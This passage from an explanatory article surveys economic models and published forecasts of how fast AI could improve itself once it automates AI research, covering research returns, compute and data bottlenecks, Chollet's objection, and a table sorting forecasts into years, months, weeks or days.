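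They also have to guess how far software can improve. They assume that training the first such AI takes about 10,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in 30 years of learning, and that a program could eventually learn far more efficiently than a brain. From this they estimate that software could become between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times as efficient, which they equate to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. In their model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit.

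Simulations with many combinations of these assumptions give the following probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. About a tenth of the simulations come close to a year of progress per week, since ten years in four months is a year every 12 days. Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI. Even with 16 years of possible progress left, a pace of one year per week would use it up in 16 weeks, and a pace of one year per day in 16 days.

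The forecast assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe or legal. It also assumes a fixed number of chips, which makes it more conservative, since companies would probably keep buying more. Allowing for retraining barely changes the probabilities, provided training runs get shorter as progress speeds up.

### Can more thinking make up for too few chips?

AI researchers need chips to run experiments. If thinking and chips are *substitutes*, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If they are *complements*, each experiment needs a certain amount of computing no matter how clever its designer is, so more thinking adds little once all the chips are busy.

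Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true from how AI companies divide their spending between computing and staff. When computing becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures this response as the percentage by which computing per employee rises when staff become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing. Computing and staff are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

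Using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two ways of counting:

- When they counted the total amount of computing for research, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes computing and thinking strong substitutes.
- When they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

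The answers differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. A company that spends more on computing might be switching to a cheaper input or paying more for experiments it can't do without.

The data can't show which estimate is right. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. Assuming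 the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change in the ratio over time could.

If the second answer is right, a software intelligence explosion is very unlikely. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because developers would use them to train more capable models, and the experiments would have to grow too. The best way to ease the bottleneck would be to learn more from small experiments. If experiments a thousandth of the size were just as informative, researchers could run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but don't know how much further this can go.

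### More copies or more capable AI?

Using a single value of r implies that enough mediocre researchers are equal to one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli therefore separates improvements in *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in *efficiency*, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI still can't do. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

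Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while the research workforce grows about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. For capability, he uses the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. After removing the growth that came from more computing, he gets returns of 3.45.

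Both figures are above 1 but very uncertain, and both conditions hold in only 49 percent of his simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier limit, since it has the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurs in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

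Returns only slightly above 1 wouldn't compress years into days. In the simple example at the start of this section, with an r of 1.07 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, research would take more than seven years to reach ten times today's pace. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, which could slow progress further.

### Is the feedback loop already strong enough?

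Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI speeds up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for this to happen.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. If those 16 points accounted for all of that gain, each point would have raised productivity by about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and the top of that range works out to about 4 percent per point.

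So the loop probably isn't strong enough yet. But the 15 percent threshold applies only if the returns to research are 1. If they were 1.9, the threshold would be about 8 percent, and the engineers' figure would just exceed it. The loop also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

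### Will AI run out of data?

AI also needs data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, the supply of data on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

An article from Forethought argues that limited data needn't stop an intelligence explosion, because better software can learn as much from less data and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. With today's methods, AI might need millions of examples to learn each job, but a better learning algorithm could need no more than a person does. Forethought estimates that collecting even that smaller number would take a few months, so AI still wouldn't master most jobs within days under this optimistic scenario.

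Forethought takes two other problems more seriously. The first is that people can now write high-quality examples for AI to copy, but an AI better than any human would have to produce its own. The second is that today's AI has learned current research methods from an enormous number of human explanations. If an AI invented a new method, there would be no such explanations, and the AI might understand the new method less well than the ones it replaced.

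The article accepts that these problems would slow progress but argues that they would slow every step about equally. If each step took 50 percent longer, Chan and colleagues' 17 months would become about 26, and progress would still accelerate. But if good data became harder to produce with every generation, the delay would grow and could cancel the acceleration.

A bigger problem with computing, which Forethought concedes, is that some new algorithms help only when developers also train larger models. If progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, r would be half as large, and every central estimate in the table above would fall below 1.

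### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the original ARC-AGI test, argues in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science already improves itself without explosive growth in progress. Discoveries give scientists better tools, and the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years. Yet he thinks physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half century. He attributes this to the easiest discoveries coming first, large fields being harder to coordinate, and new researchers needing more training. He expects a self-improving AI to face similar obstacles.

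Estimates of r already account for some of this. If AI algorithms improve at a steady rate while the number of researchers more than doubles each year, the estimate of r is lower than it would be with a constant workforce. "Steady" progress can also mean exponential growth, such as when one discovery each decade doubles a technology's efficiency.

A second reply is that better AI software immediately makes it possible to run more AI researchers, whereas better science doesn't automatically create more scientists. Chan and colleagues say the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold. After full automation, the AI workforce could grow that much within months or years, even if efficiency improved no faster than it does today.

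This is a real difference, but it also means the models have to predict something nobody has observed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year. Chollet could be right that the obstacles get much worse when effort grows so quickly.

### Years, months, weeks or days?

The forecasts don't all measure the same thing, but they fall roughly into four groups by how long the main acceleration takes once AI can do most or all of the research.

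| Duration | Forecasts | What could move a forecast to the next group |
|---|---|---|
| Years, or no explosion | Chollet expects none. Hanson expects years. Chan and colleagues project about a year and a half to reach ten times today's pace. | A large jump in speed as soon as AI takes over, without a shortage of chips |
| Months | Davidson and Houlden think at least three years of progress in one year is likely. By their rough conversion, the *AI 2027* scenario has about ten years of progress in 13 months. | Large improvements without long new training runs |
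| Weeks | Shulman suggests that fast emulations could build a superhuman AI within a month. Davidson's fastest case without retraining takes 1.3 months. | Almost no waiting for experiments, and r well above 1 until AI is far beyond human level |
| Days | Bostrom considers this plausible. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff takes days or hours. | |

The timing depends heavily on the size of the initial jump. If Chan and colleagues' projection started at eight times today's pace, which is Davidson and Houlden's median, AI would reach a year of progress per week after about two months, and a year per day about ten days later. Neither group proposes this combination, which assumes that extra researchers help as much as in the first projection and that experiments and training runs never delay them.
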